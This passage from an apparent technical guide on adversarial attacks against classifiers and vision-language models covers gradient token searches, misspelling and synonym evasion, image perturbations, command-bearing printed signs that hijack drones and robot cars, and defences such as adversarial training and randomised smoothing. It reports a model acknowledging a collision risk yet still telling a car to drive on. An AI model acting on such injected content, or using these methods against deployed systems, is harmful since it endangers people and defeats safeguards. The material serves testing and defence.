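Suppose $e_a=(1,0)$ and $g=(0.5,-2)$. A replacement at $(1.2,0.9)$ should change the loss by $0.1-1.8=-1.7$, and one at $(0,0.2)$ by $-0.5-0.4=-0.9$. These estimates are reliable only for small moves, and changing a word is a large move, so the attacker runs the model on both replacements. If the real changes are −0.3 and −0.8, the attacker keeps the second replacement.

Greedy coordinate gradient, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), swaps one token at a time over many steps. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each step has a million possible swaps. The attacker ranks them with one gradient computation, tries a few hundred of the promising ones and keeps the best. Computing the gradient requires the parameters of the target or of a substitute model. The result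 usually looks like gibberish because the loss doesn't reward readable text, so the attack is useful only if nobody reads the input and no filter checks for nonsense.

Searching over tokens works less well than following a gradient over pixels, so a failed attack is even weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image model. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that most of the published language-model defences they tested failed against attackers who adapted to each defence.

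### Misleading a text classifier

A spam filter's tokeniser splits each message into tokens. Common words usually get their own token, while unfamiliar spellings are split into fragments. Suppose a simple filter adds up a weight for each token and blocks any message that scores 3 or more. "Winner" has a weight of 2, "prize" 1.5 and "claim" 0.5, so a message with all three scores 4. If the spammer misspells "winner" and the fragments have a total weight of 0.3, the score falls to 2.3 and the message gets through, although people can still understand it. Look-alike letters and odd spacing can have the same effect.

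Neural classifiers are harder to mislead in this way, because they can often infer a damaged word from its neighbours, especially if their training data contained misspellings. Attackers can use synonyms instead. If the classifier returns a score, they can delete each word in turn to find out which ones affect it most, which takes 100 queries for a 100-word message. Choosing the replacements is harder, because ten words with five synonyms each allow $6^{10}$ versions, or about 60 million. Attackers therefore usually change one word at a time and keep each change that lowers the score.

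The tester should attack the classifier together with any step that cleans up the text before classification, since a spelling corrector might undo the attack. They should also check that the altered messages still mean the same thing, by showing them to people who haven't seen the originals and asking what the sender wants.

### From "stop" to "go"

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, published in January 2026, applies the image attack to PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model from Google. Given a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", the model outputs "stop". The attacker has the model's parameters and knows the question, but can change only the image.

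Before writing each token, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and in this test it always wrote the highest-scoring one. The attack used the score for "stop" minus the score for "go" as its loss and lowered that loss over 20 steps.

| Step | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" | Which is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | "stop", by a factor of 3.7 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | "go", by a factor of 66 |
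| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 | "go", by a factor of 730 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | "go", by a factor of about 3,400 |

The last column follows from how models turn scores into probabilities, where a lead of $s$ points makes one token $e^s$ times as likely as another. About 80% of the swing came from the falling score for "stop", and the score for "go" hardly rose after step 8. Since the loss compares only these two words, it could keep improving even if a third word scored higher than both. The tester therefore has to check what the model writes, which in this case was "go".

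NVIDIA then ran the same procedure with "eject" as the desired word, and the model answered "eject". Developers who build a system around a stop-or-go question are unlikely to plan for that answer, but the model isn't limited to those two words. An attacker can aim for any of the roughly quarter of a million tokens in its vocabulary. The test should therefore include the software that receives the answer. A controller that stays put unless it reads "go" will mishandle far fewer unexpected words than one that drives on unless it reads "stop", which will mishandle all of them.

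To simulate a sticker, NVIDIA also tried changing only the pixels in a white square of the image. It considers the resulting patches too brittle to work in print. The optimisation used a single photograph, with the square in one exact position. PaliGemma 2's encoder cuts the picture into small tiles, so moving the patch by a few pixels changes what falls into each tile. A real camera also adds noise, shadows and different light. A printed version would need to be optimised by averaging over many random views, as described earlier for road signs.

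NVIDIA points out that some software agents work from screenshots, and that an advertiser controls part of what they see. A screenshot has no shadows or camera noise, so a brittle patch probably has a better chance of working in a web advert than in front of a camera, although a change in the page's layout could still stop it working.

### Perturbation, jailbreak or injected instruction

People often confuse three kinds of attack on these models. A small perturbation makes the model misperceive its input, and a jailbreak makes it bypass its safeguards. An injected instruction is a command, hidden or visible, in content such as a web page, that the model follows as if it came from the user. Most of the messages to AI analysts that have been found in malware are injected instructions.

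*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* gives a clear example of a perturbation. The researchers altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would mistake it for a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models tested described the drug as safe during pregnancy in all five tries. The models gave a reasonable answer about the wrong drug, without breaking any rule or following a hidden command, so training them to refuse harmful requests would not have helped.

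One attack can be both a perturbation and a jailbreak, because "perturbation" describes how the attacker changed the input and "jailbreak" describes what the model did as a result. Florida International University (FIU, 2026) describes JaiLIP, which alters images to get around a model's safeguards. The technology site Digital Trends reports that the altered images nearly doubled the rate of harmful responses from BLIP-2, a research model.

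Image jailbreaks transfer between models much less reliably than perturbations that only make a model misrecognise a picture. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, had little success making an image jailbreak from one model work on another. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* attributes the more reliable transfer of misrecognition attacks to low-level visual representations that different models share. A company whose product resists image jailbreaks made on other models therefore can't conclude that the product also recognises altered pictures correctly.

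When an attack succeeds, the tester can ask the model to describe the input. If the description is wrong, the model has misperceived it. If the description is right and includes the attacker's text, the model probably took that text as a command.

### Signs that carry commands

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked robots with human-readable signs. Their university's announcement, *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (UC Santa Cruz, 2026), classifies this as "environmental indirect prompt injection".

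The tests covered three tasks. In the first, a drone has to make an emergency landing, and a vision-language model chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof saying that it is safe. In the second, DriveLM, a research driving system, picks an action after a vision-language model answers a series of questions about the road. The attacker's sign carries a command to take a different action. In the third, CloudTrack, a tracking program for drones, looks for a police car, and the sign labels an ordinary car as one.

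The attackers could query the target model but had no access to its parameters. A second language model proposed short phrases and received feedback on which ones worked. A random search then combined the phrases with different colours.

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that the simulated drone chose the wrong roof 68.1% of the time. The current version of the paper gives 72.8% for the drone and 81.8% for DriveLM. Both systems used OpenAI's GPT-4o and were tested on the images the researchers had used to design the signs. The table gives results for new images. "No sign" is how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer without a sign.

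| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The signs worked almost as well against GPT-4o on new images as on the old ones. Against InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, their success rate on DriveLM was 51.3%, but this overstates the signs' effect because the model made the same choice a third of the time with no sign present.

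Burbano and colleagues tested the machines' actions as well as the models' answers. In a flight simulator, the drone always went to the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to a roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs when there was one. They then printed signs to test a small robot car with another vehicle in its way. GPT-4o instructed the car to keep driving 4.3% of the time without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. In one case, the model's output mentioned the sign and stated that moving forward could cause a collision, but still instructed the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

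The attack uses a visible sign, but its success depends on wording and colour details that a person would ignore. In the landing test with GPT-4o, well-chosen words worked 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% in optimised colours, while poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked 6.3% of the time. One failed test with a plain sign is therefore little evidence that a model resists the attack.

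For comparison, the researchers optimised an ordinary adversarial patch with full access to LLaVA-1.6, another open model. A patch covering 5.5% of the image made the model choose the wrong roof 10% of the time, and one covering 64% did so 40% of the time. The signs look far more effective, but their results come from different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

All three systems are research prototypes, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current product could do much better or worse. But the problem has no easy fix because, as Burbano and colleagues point out, a vehicle that ignored all written instructions would also ignore a road worker's sign.

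### Do perturbed images transfer to commercial models?

To attack a commercial model, attackers usually use open image encoders as substitutes. A common choice is CLIP, a family of encoders trained to match pictures with captions. The attacker picks a source picture, which people will see, and a target picture, which the model should perceive instead. With $E$ for the set of encoders, they look for the image $x$ that maximises

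$$\sum_{f\in E}\cos\big(f(x),f(x_{\text{target}})\big), \qquad \|x-x_{\text{source}}\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Using several encoders favours changes that work on all of them, and these are more likely to work on an unknown encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that direct transfer worked less well on commercial models than on open ones, so it used several substitutes and varied the input images when attacking the commercial models.

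Jia, Qin and colleagues ran the largest recent test in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026). They made 1,000 altered photographs using five open substitute models and a perturbation budget of 16/255, then asked each commercial model to describe the photographs in at most 25 words. A separate model, GPT-4o, rated from 0 to 1 how similar each description was to the same commercial model's description of the target picture. A score of at least 0.5 counted as success.

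The attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on average across six commercial models, ranging from 67.2% on GPT-5.4 to 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026, the researchers tested five newer models, and the average was 66.7%. This drop may not mean that models are becoming much more robust, because three of the five newer models came from OpenAI, whose models were the hardest to fool in both rounds. If each company counts equally, the average falls only from 75% to 72%. The newer Gemini model was also easier to fool than either of the older Gemini models.

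Randomly changing the brightness and colour balance during optimisation contributed to the method's success. In a smaller test, removing this step lowered the success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%. Compressing the images as JPEGs, which many products do anyway, lowered it only to 80.3%.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* used plain projected gradient descent on open CLIP models, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, to alter photographs of ten celebrities so that each would pass for each of the other nine. Four models named the intended person in 22% to 54% of cases, but failed to name the real one in 84% to 96%. If the attacker only has to stop the model recognising someone, the first range seriously understates the risk. In another test, an image generator that had refused all requests to put public figures in a new scene accepted 86% of them after the perturbation.

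Visible text makes the attack harder because these models read text well. The attack on the drug packages needed a perturbation budget of 32/255. The attack on a news article failed when the question directed the model to the article's text.

Attack success also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. The attack in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) used eight open encoders and up to 121 queries per image to find which parts of the image the target model relied on. On GPT-5, it succeeded 26% of the time at 4/255, 82% at 8/255 and 97% at 16/255. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded at most 5% of the time at 8/255, but 70% at 16/255. Without any queries to the target, it still reached 93% on GPT-5 and 64% on Claude at 16/255. A tester who tried only 8/255 could have concluded that Claude was nearly safe.

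### Scoring open-ended answers

The 97% success rate on GPT-5 depends on a lenient standard. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted an attack as successful at a similarity score of 0.3, and they also report results at higher thresholds.

| Score required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

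The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the headline figure of 85% is higher than the 77.6% that Jia and colleagues report, but it falls to 59% at their threshold of 0.5. Even then, the two studies aren't fully comparable, because they used different images and substitute models. An older attack, FOA-Attack, scored 47% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the study with the stricter threshold and only 20% in the other.

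No threshold suits every purpose. Reporting "a dog on a beach" when the target picture shows a brown dog on a surfboard is a serious mistake for some products and a harmless one for others. It is better to write a yes-or-no question based on the threat model before the test, such as "Does the answer say that this drug is safe in pregnancy?", and to report the full range of thresholds only where no such question fits.

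The judge needs testing as well. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had three people check 300 answers, and the majority agreed with the automatic judge on 93.7% of them. That sounds reassuring, but the published totals imply that the judge missed 7 of the 233 real successes and wrongly counted 12 of the 67 failures as successes. It was therefore wrong about 18% of the failures. Let $o$ be the success rate that a judge reports, $a$ the share of failures it counts as successes and $b$ the share of successes it misses. The true rate is then

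$$p=\frac{o-a}{1-a-b}.$$

With $a=0.18$ and $b=0.03$, a reported success rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of about 15%, and an attack that never worked would still have a reported success rate of 18%. The correction is rough because a judge's error rates may differ between models, but it shows why low success rates need more human checking than high ones.

An attack's score can also depend on the sample of images. Jia and colleagues ran some of their tests on only 100 image pairs, and their attack and two older ones all scored about 10 points higher on those than on the full 1,000. The smaller sample was evidently easier, so anyone comparing two attacks should run both on the same images.

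Models can also answer the same question differently each time. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* altered eight photographs of historical events so that models would call them fake, and asked about each one five times. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of tries, but it called seven or more of the eight fake at least once. The average matters if each user asks once, but the share of photographs called fake at least once matters more if an attacker can keep asking and publish the answer they like.

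When a product acts on the model's answer, testers can avoid most of these difficulties by scoring the action. The simulated drone lands on one roof or the other, and a shopping assistant recommends one of two watches, so testers can see whether an attack worked without a similarity score. In one shopping test, all six models preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one until the researchers altered the cheaper watch's picture to resemble a Rolex. All six then recommended the cheaper watch.

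## Training and certifying models that resist perturbation

The most widely used way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, in which the developer trains it on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made it as large as the budget allows:

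$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\text{size}(d)\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+d,\,y)\Big].$$

In adversarial training, the developer chooses model weights that minimize the highest loss an attacker could cause with an allowed change to the input. Nobody can find the true worst change for a deep network, so the developer searches for a damaging one with projected gradient descent and trains the model on the result.

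### One training step

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the CIFAR-10 network that leads RobustBench. Each step of their training works roughly like this:

1. Draw a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
3. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent against the model's current parameters, with a step size of 2/255.
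4. Compute the loss and adjust the parameters to lower it.
5. Throw the altered images away.

The TRADES loss adds the ordinary loss on the original image to a measure of how much the model's output changes between the original and the altered image. The developer chooses a weight $\beta$ for this second term, and a larger $\beta$ puts more emphasis on robustness.

The altered images are no use in later training steps because they target parameters that have since changed. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks can learn to resist those images but remain vulnerable to new ones.

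With ten attack steps, each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary training step. An attack step takes less compute than an ordinary training step because it needs a gradient for the image but not for the parameters. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, a 2024 paper, identifies the extra compute as the main obstacle to using the method on large models.

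### Why clean accuracy falls

Suppose a classifier must separate two classes using one strong feature and 1,000 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and points to the right class 90% of the time. Each weak feature averages 0.03 towards the right class, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.3. The sum of the weak features identifies the right class 99.9% of the time, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way relies on them.

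An attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.05 can make every faint feature favor the wrong class by 0.02, which cuts accuracy to about 2%. The same budget hardly changes the strong feature. A model hardened against this attacker has to ignore the faint features. It is then right 90% of the time with or without an attack, which is 9.9 points below the unhardened model's accuracy on clean inputs.

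In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used an example of this kind to argue that the trade-off is inherent rather than a result of poor training. This is true of the example, but it may not be true of image recognition, because people recognise photographs accurately without relying on such faint patterns.

Papers on hardened models usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary model would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that figure for all 186 hardened models on RobustBench. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. CIFAR-100 contains small images like those in CIFAR-10, but sorted into 100 classes.

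| Images and budget | All hardened models, against an ordinary model of the same design | Ten most robust models, against the best ordinary model of any design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The first column leaves out models that Bunzel could match only approximately, so its CIFAR-100 figure is based on only ten models. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained the same ImageNet designs both ways and found a loss of about 10 points, consistent with the table.

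Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network misclassifies 6.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. The difference is only 5.8 percentage points, but it means nearly 13 times as many mistakes.

Developers can recover some of the clean accuracy lost to hardening. MixedNUTS, which combines a hardened network with an ordinary one, has 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench. The leading entry has 75.2% and 42.7%. Giving up less than one point of robustness for about eight points of clean accuracy looks worthwhile for most products. Tuning $\beta$ can also help. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), lowered it from 5 to 2 and gained 1.8 points of clean accuracy with no loss of robustness.

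### Progress since 2018

The table lists the best robust accuracy on RobustBench among models from each year, with clean accuracy in brackets. It leaves out years without a new record. The perturbation budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, so the two columns aren't comparable.

| Year | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% (87.1%) | – |
| 2019 | 59.5% (89.7%) | 29.2% (62.6%) |
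| 2020 | 65.9% (91.1%) | 38.1% (68.5%) |
| 2021 | 66.6% (92.2%) | – |
| 2022 | – | 47.6% (73.8%) |
| 2023 | 71.1% (93.3%) | 59.7% (78.6%) |
| 2024 | 73.7% (93.7%) | – |

Ordinary networks score 0% on both. On CIFAR-10, half of the improvement since 2018 came in the first year, and robust accuracy rose by less than eight points from 2020 to 2024. Clean accuracy rose too, so the gains in robustness didn't come with more mistakes on unperturbed images.

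The leaderboard is also out of date. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that its newest model dated from 2024. Wu and colleagues' best network isn't listed, although its 75.0% robust accuracy and 95.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both higher than the top entry's.

### Where the protection stops

The example with faint features also shows why protection weakens when an attacker's budget exceeds the one used in training. A model hardened at 0.05 can still use features that lean by 0.06, and an attacker with a budget of 0.08 can reverse those features.

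Protection also depends on how the image is changed. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three hardened ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unusually bad case, and adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage. But robust accuracy at 8/255 would not have predicted either result.

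Deliberate attacks of different kinds are even harder to resist. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that ran nine attacks at 20 strengths against 16 models. When each model faced the attack that was worst for it, accuracy fell below random guessing.

The developer has to train the network on the changes listed in the threat model. For a road sign, those are stickers and shadows, and training a network against faint changes to every pixel may not protect it from them at all.

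Retraining a large model for every new attack takes a lot of computation. *Elytra* (Neddo, Atindama and colleagues, 2025) proposes "security patches" for road-sign classifiers. The developer keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on for each kind of attack, which means adjusting 99.7% fewer parameters. The patches improved accuracy under attack by up to 24 points, and training them was up to 15 times faster than retraining the whole model.

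Each add-on, however, was trained on attacks made beforehand against the unpatched model. Ordinary adversarial training avoids this shortcut by making new attacks at every step. Before relying on such a patch, an assessor should ask how accurate the patched model is against attacks that use its own gradients.

### What more data and computing power can buy

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 came from too little scale. The original training set has only 50,000 images, so leading methods add millions of synthetic ones from an image generator. They trained eight sizes of network on up to five amounts of synthetic data, and fitted the loss with

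$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $a$ and $b$ are constants. The first two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters and data. The last one, $E$, stays however much they spend, though better synthetic images lower it.

The fit implied that the previous record holder was too large and had trained on too few images. A network less than a third of the size, trained with the same computing budget, scored about a point higher. The largest network in the study trained on 300 million different synthetic images and reached 73.7%.

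Under the forecast, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

Part of that ceiling comes from the test itself. Three people and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. On 727 of them, too few of the four could identify the original class with any confidence. Some of these images had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed a different object. With those 727 excluded from the test set, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%. Assuming that people would correctly classify every image that the network did, their average accuracy on the full set was 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

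All three people belonged to the research team, so the exact figure is uncertain. It is still a good reason not to treat 100% as the target at 8/255, and it shows that a conventional perturbation budget can be too large for the images it is applied to.

Work since then mostly fits the forecast of slow gains that require a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues trained vision transformers, which split an image into tiles, and started from 71.3% robust accuracy. A larger network added 0.9 points, and training three times as long added 1.2. With the larger network and five times the training, they reached 75.0%. Synthetic data helped far more. In a smaller test, making nine tenths of the images synthetic raised accuracy under a 40-step attack to 73.8%, from 56.9% with the original images alone.

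*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the attack success rate by 13 points. That figure is an average over random noise, masks laid over the picture and common image damage, and it includes no gradient attacks. It therefore supports buying a larger model to withstand accidents and crude tampering, but is not evidence that a larger model resists gradient attacks.

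*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* offers a reason why scaling up the same training method may not be enough. The researchers repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with 90% confidence. They then measured the dimension of the resulting set of images, meaning the number of independent directions in which they varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20. If the images a network classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower dimensions, but even the best were far above real photographs. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show developers how to lower the dimension.

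### Randomised smoothing

Robust accuracy is only an upper limit, whereas certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated size can alter the model's answer on a given input. The method that scales best to large networks is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues established in 2019. It treats the network as a black box:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every colour value of each copy.
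2. Classify each copy with a base model that has trained on noisy images.
3. Return the class that gets the most votes.
4. From the vote count, work out a lower limit $p$ on the probability that a new noisy copy would also get that class.
5. If $p$ is above one half, the answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1 for about 0.84 and 2.33 for 0.99. With pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the safe radius is $0.5\times2.326\approx1.16$.

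The proof works by finding the worst possible base model. An attacker who changes the image by a distance $r$ shifts all the noisy copies by $r$. The correct class loses the most votes if the model's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to that shift. If 99% of the copies start on the correct side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original image, and after the shift the share on the correct side is $\Phi(2.33-r/\sigma)$. With $\sigma=0.5$, that share is 91% at $r=0.5$, 63% at $r=1$ and 50% at $r=1.16$. Any other model that starts with 99% keeps at least as many votes, so the certificate holds without any knowledge of the network's internals.

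Certification requires running the model on many noisy copies of each image. Being 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99 takes at least 688 copies, even if the model gives them all the same label. With $\sigma=0.5$ and complete agreement, 100 copies certify a radius of 0.75, 1,000 copies certify 1.23 and 100,000 copies certify 1.91. A product that needs only the majority vote, without a certificate, can use fewer.

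### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows only that the answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong. It applies to the voting procedure, not to the base model on its own. The certificate itself also has a small chance of being wrong (0.1% in the example), because it is estimated from a sample of noise.

The larger problem is that a limit on Euclidean length doesn't match what attackers do. The usual test budget on CIFAR-10 allows each of the 3,072 values to change by up to 8/255. Changing them all by that much gives a length of 1.74, which a radius of 1.16 doesn't cover. Covering it with $\sigma=0.5$ would require $p$ of about 0.99975. A sticker is far outside the radius, since turning a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white gives a length of about 17. Rotating or cropping the picture usually exceeds the radius as well. Gaussian noise can't be meaningfully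 added to text or program files, so developers have tried masking or deleting random pieces instead.

A larger $\sigma$ extends the radius but adds more noise to the image, which causes the base model to make more mistakes. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reduced this problem by putting a ready-made denoising model in front of the classifier. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations of length up to 0.5, compared with 49% in Cohen and colleagues' original work. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels changes each colour value by only a third of one level on a scale of 0 to 255.

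Networks with provable guarantees for the maximum norm lose much more accuracy. RobustBench lists one such network at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which dates from 2020 and uses a different method. It has 32.2% certified accuracy and 32.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the proof is nearly as tight as possible. But its clean accuracy is only 44.7%, less than half that of an ordinary network.

### Input cleaning and other add-ons

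Cleaning the inputs, for example by blurring, compressing or redrawing each image before classification, would take less work than changing the model, but an attacker who knows about the cleaning step can include it in the attack and look for changes that survive it. JPEG compression barely reduced the success of the transfer attacks on commercial models described earlier.

Random changes to the input have a similar weakness, because the attacker can average over them or try again. If a random shift defeats an attack nine times out of ten, an attacker who sends the same image 22 times has a 90% chance of getting through at least once. Smoothing also relies on randomness, but it takes a vote over many draws, and its proof holds even against the best possible attacker.

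RobustBench excludes defences that use random steps, run an optimisation for each input or have gradients that are generally zero. Croce and colleagues say such defences often do little more than mask gradients, unless they come with a proof of robustness.

Even some add-ons that pass this screen have not held up. MeanSparse flattens small variations inside an already hardened network. Stable Neural ODE adds a block meant to pull a disturbed input back towards a stable answer. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

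| Add-on | Hardened network alone | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, on an earlier network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

Each add-on seemed to help until somebody adapted the attack to it. The testers attacked MeanSparse by computing gradients as if the flattening weren't there, and attacked the other add-on by transferring attacks from the original network. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone, and so names a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10. A buyer should look at the column for the best known attack instead.

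### Hardening language models

Adversarial training also works on language models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses the training of spam classifiers built on Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes. In each round, the developer runs a gradient-guided token search against the current classifier and trains on the results. The search grows from 8 to 64 iterations as training proceeds. The developer aims to bring the success rate of a stronger, 128-iteration search below 10%.

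For this task, the computing power needed to reach that goal grew with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{0.60}$, more slowly than the computing power used for the original training. Hardening took about 0.3% as much computing power as the original training for the smallest model, and 0.03% for the largest.

The choice of training attack mattered more than model size. When developers trained against random tokens instead of the gradient-guided search, no model of any size reached the goal. The result covers only one narrow task with a clear right answer, so it doesn't show that the same training would stop a spammer who rewrites the message with synonyms, or protect a chatbot that can produce any text.

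*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that letting a model reason for longer before answering can make it considerably more resistant to attacks, even strong ones that use images, if training has already given it the ability to apply its security rules to attacked inputs. Extra reasoning did little for models without that ability. The paper also cites a contrary finding by Wu and colleagues (not the team that trained the vision transformers) that more reasoning can increase the risk if attackers can see the chain of reasoning or if the model acts on its own.

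The two results are compatible because longer reasoning gives the model more chances to detect that an instruction breaks its rules, but also gives an attacker more text to influence. It probably helps least against perturbations that change what the model perceives, because the reasoning then starts from an error, such as mistaking an acne drug for a prenatal supplement.

### Choosing a measure

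The table matches measures to ratings, and splits the medium rating by how often attacks come and how much harm each one does.

| Situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Low rating | Leave the model alone and rate it again when the facts change |
| Medium, frequent and mild, such as a spam filter | Retrain often on attackers' actual edits and on new ones made against the current model |
| Medium, rare and severe, such as a sign reader | Train on printed patches seen from many views, and limit what the car does in response to one sign |
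| High, and attackers can get the model, such as antivirus software on customers' computers | Adversarial training on the edits in the threat model, tested with full access |
| High, with small changes to images and time to spare for each decision | Randomised smoothing, if the certified radius covers the changes that matter |
| A language model that reads material from strangers | Train against the strongest attack the developer can afford, and restrict what the model can do |

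The earlier break-even calculation for hardening extends to any pair of models. Let $c$ be the clean accuracy lost, $g$ the accuracy gained under attack, and $r$ the harm of an error under attack compared with an ordinary error. The hardened model is better once the share of attacked inputs $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c}{r\,g}.$$

When all errors were equally harmful, the threshold for the hardened CIFAR-10 network of 2018 was about 13% of inputs. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it is about 1.5% compared with the ordinary network on RobustBench, and 7% compared with the best ordinary model. For the leading hardened model on ImageNet, it is about 17% compared with the best ordinary one. If errors under attack are 100 times as harmful, the ImageNet threshold falls to about 0.2%, and the CIFAR-10 thresholds fall to between 0.015% and 0.08%.

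These thresholds hold only if every attacker has full access and stays within the budget. Attackers who can only transfer examples from another model fool an ordinary model less often, so $g$ is smaller and the threshold is higher. If attackers use changes that the training didn't cover, $g$ can be zero or negative, as it was for fog, and hardening is then not worth any loss of clean accuracy.

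## Detecting a single adversarial input

Hardening a model takes a lot of computing power and usually lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. Many developers would rather leave the model unchanged and add a detector, which flags inputs as adversarial instead of trying to classify them correctly. The operator can then block a flagged input, have a person review it or ask the user for another one.

Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs flagged. Many papers instead report the AUC, the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. A detector with a high AUC can still have a poor detection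 rate at the low false-positive rates that a high-traffic product needs.

### What image detectors measure

Feature squeezing compares the model's predictions on an image and on a simplified copy, for example one that is slightly blurred or has fewer colours. Suppose a model gives an unaltered photograph of a cat 96% for "cat" before squeezing and 93% after. An altered photograph of a dog might get 95% for "cat" before and 10% after, because squeezing removed most of the perturbation. The detector flags any image whose prediction changes too much. Marshall and colleagues recommend the method partly because squeezing merges many different inputs into one, which leaves the attacker fewer to search.

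Other detectors measure how far an image is from the training data, using the model's internal features instead of its pixels. For each class $c$, the developer records the average $\mu_{cj}$ and the spread $s_{cj}$ of every feature $j$. If the model assigns a new image with features $z_j$ to class $c$, its score is

$$\sum_j\left(\frac{z_j-\mu_{cj}}{s_{cj}}\right)^2.$$

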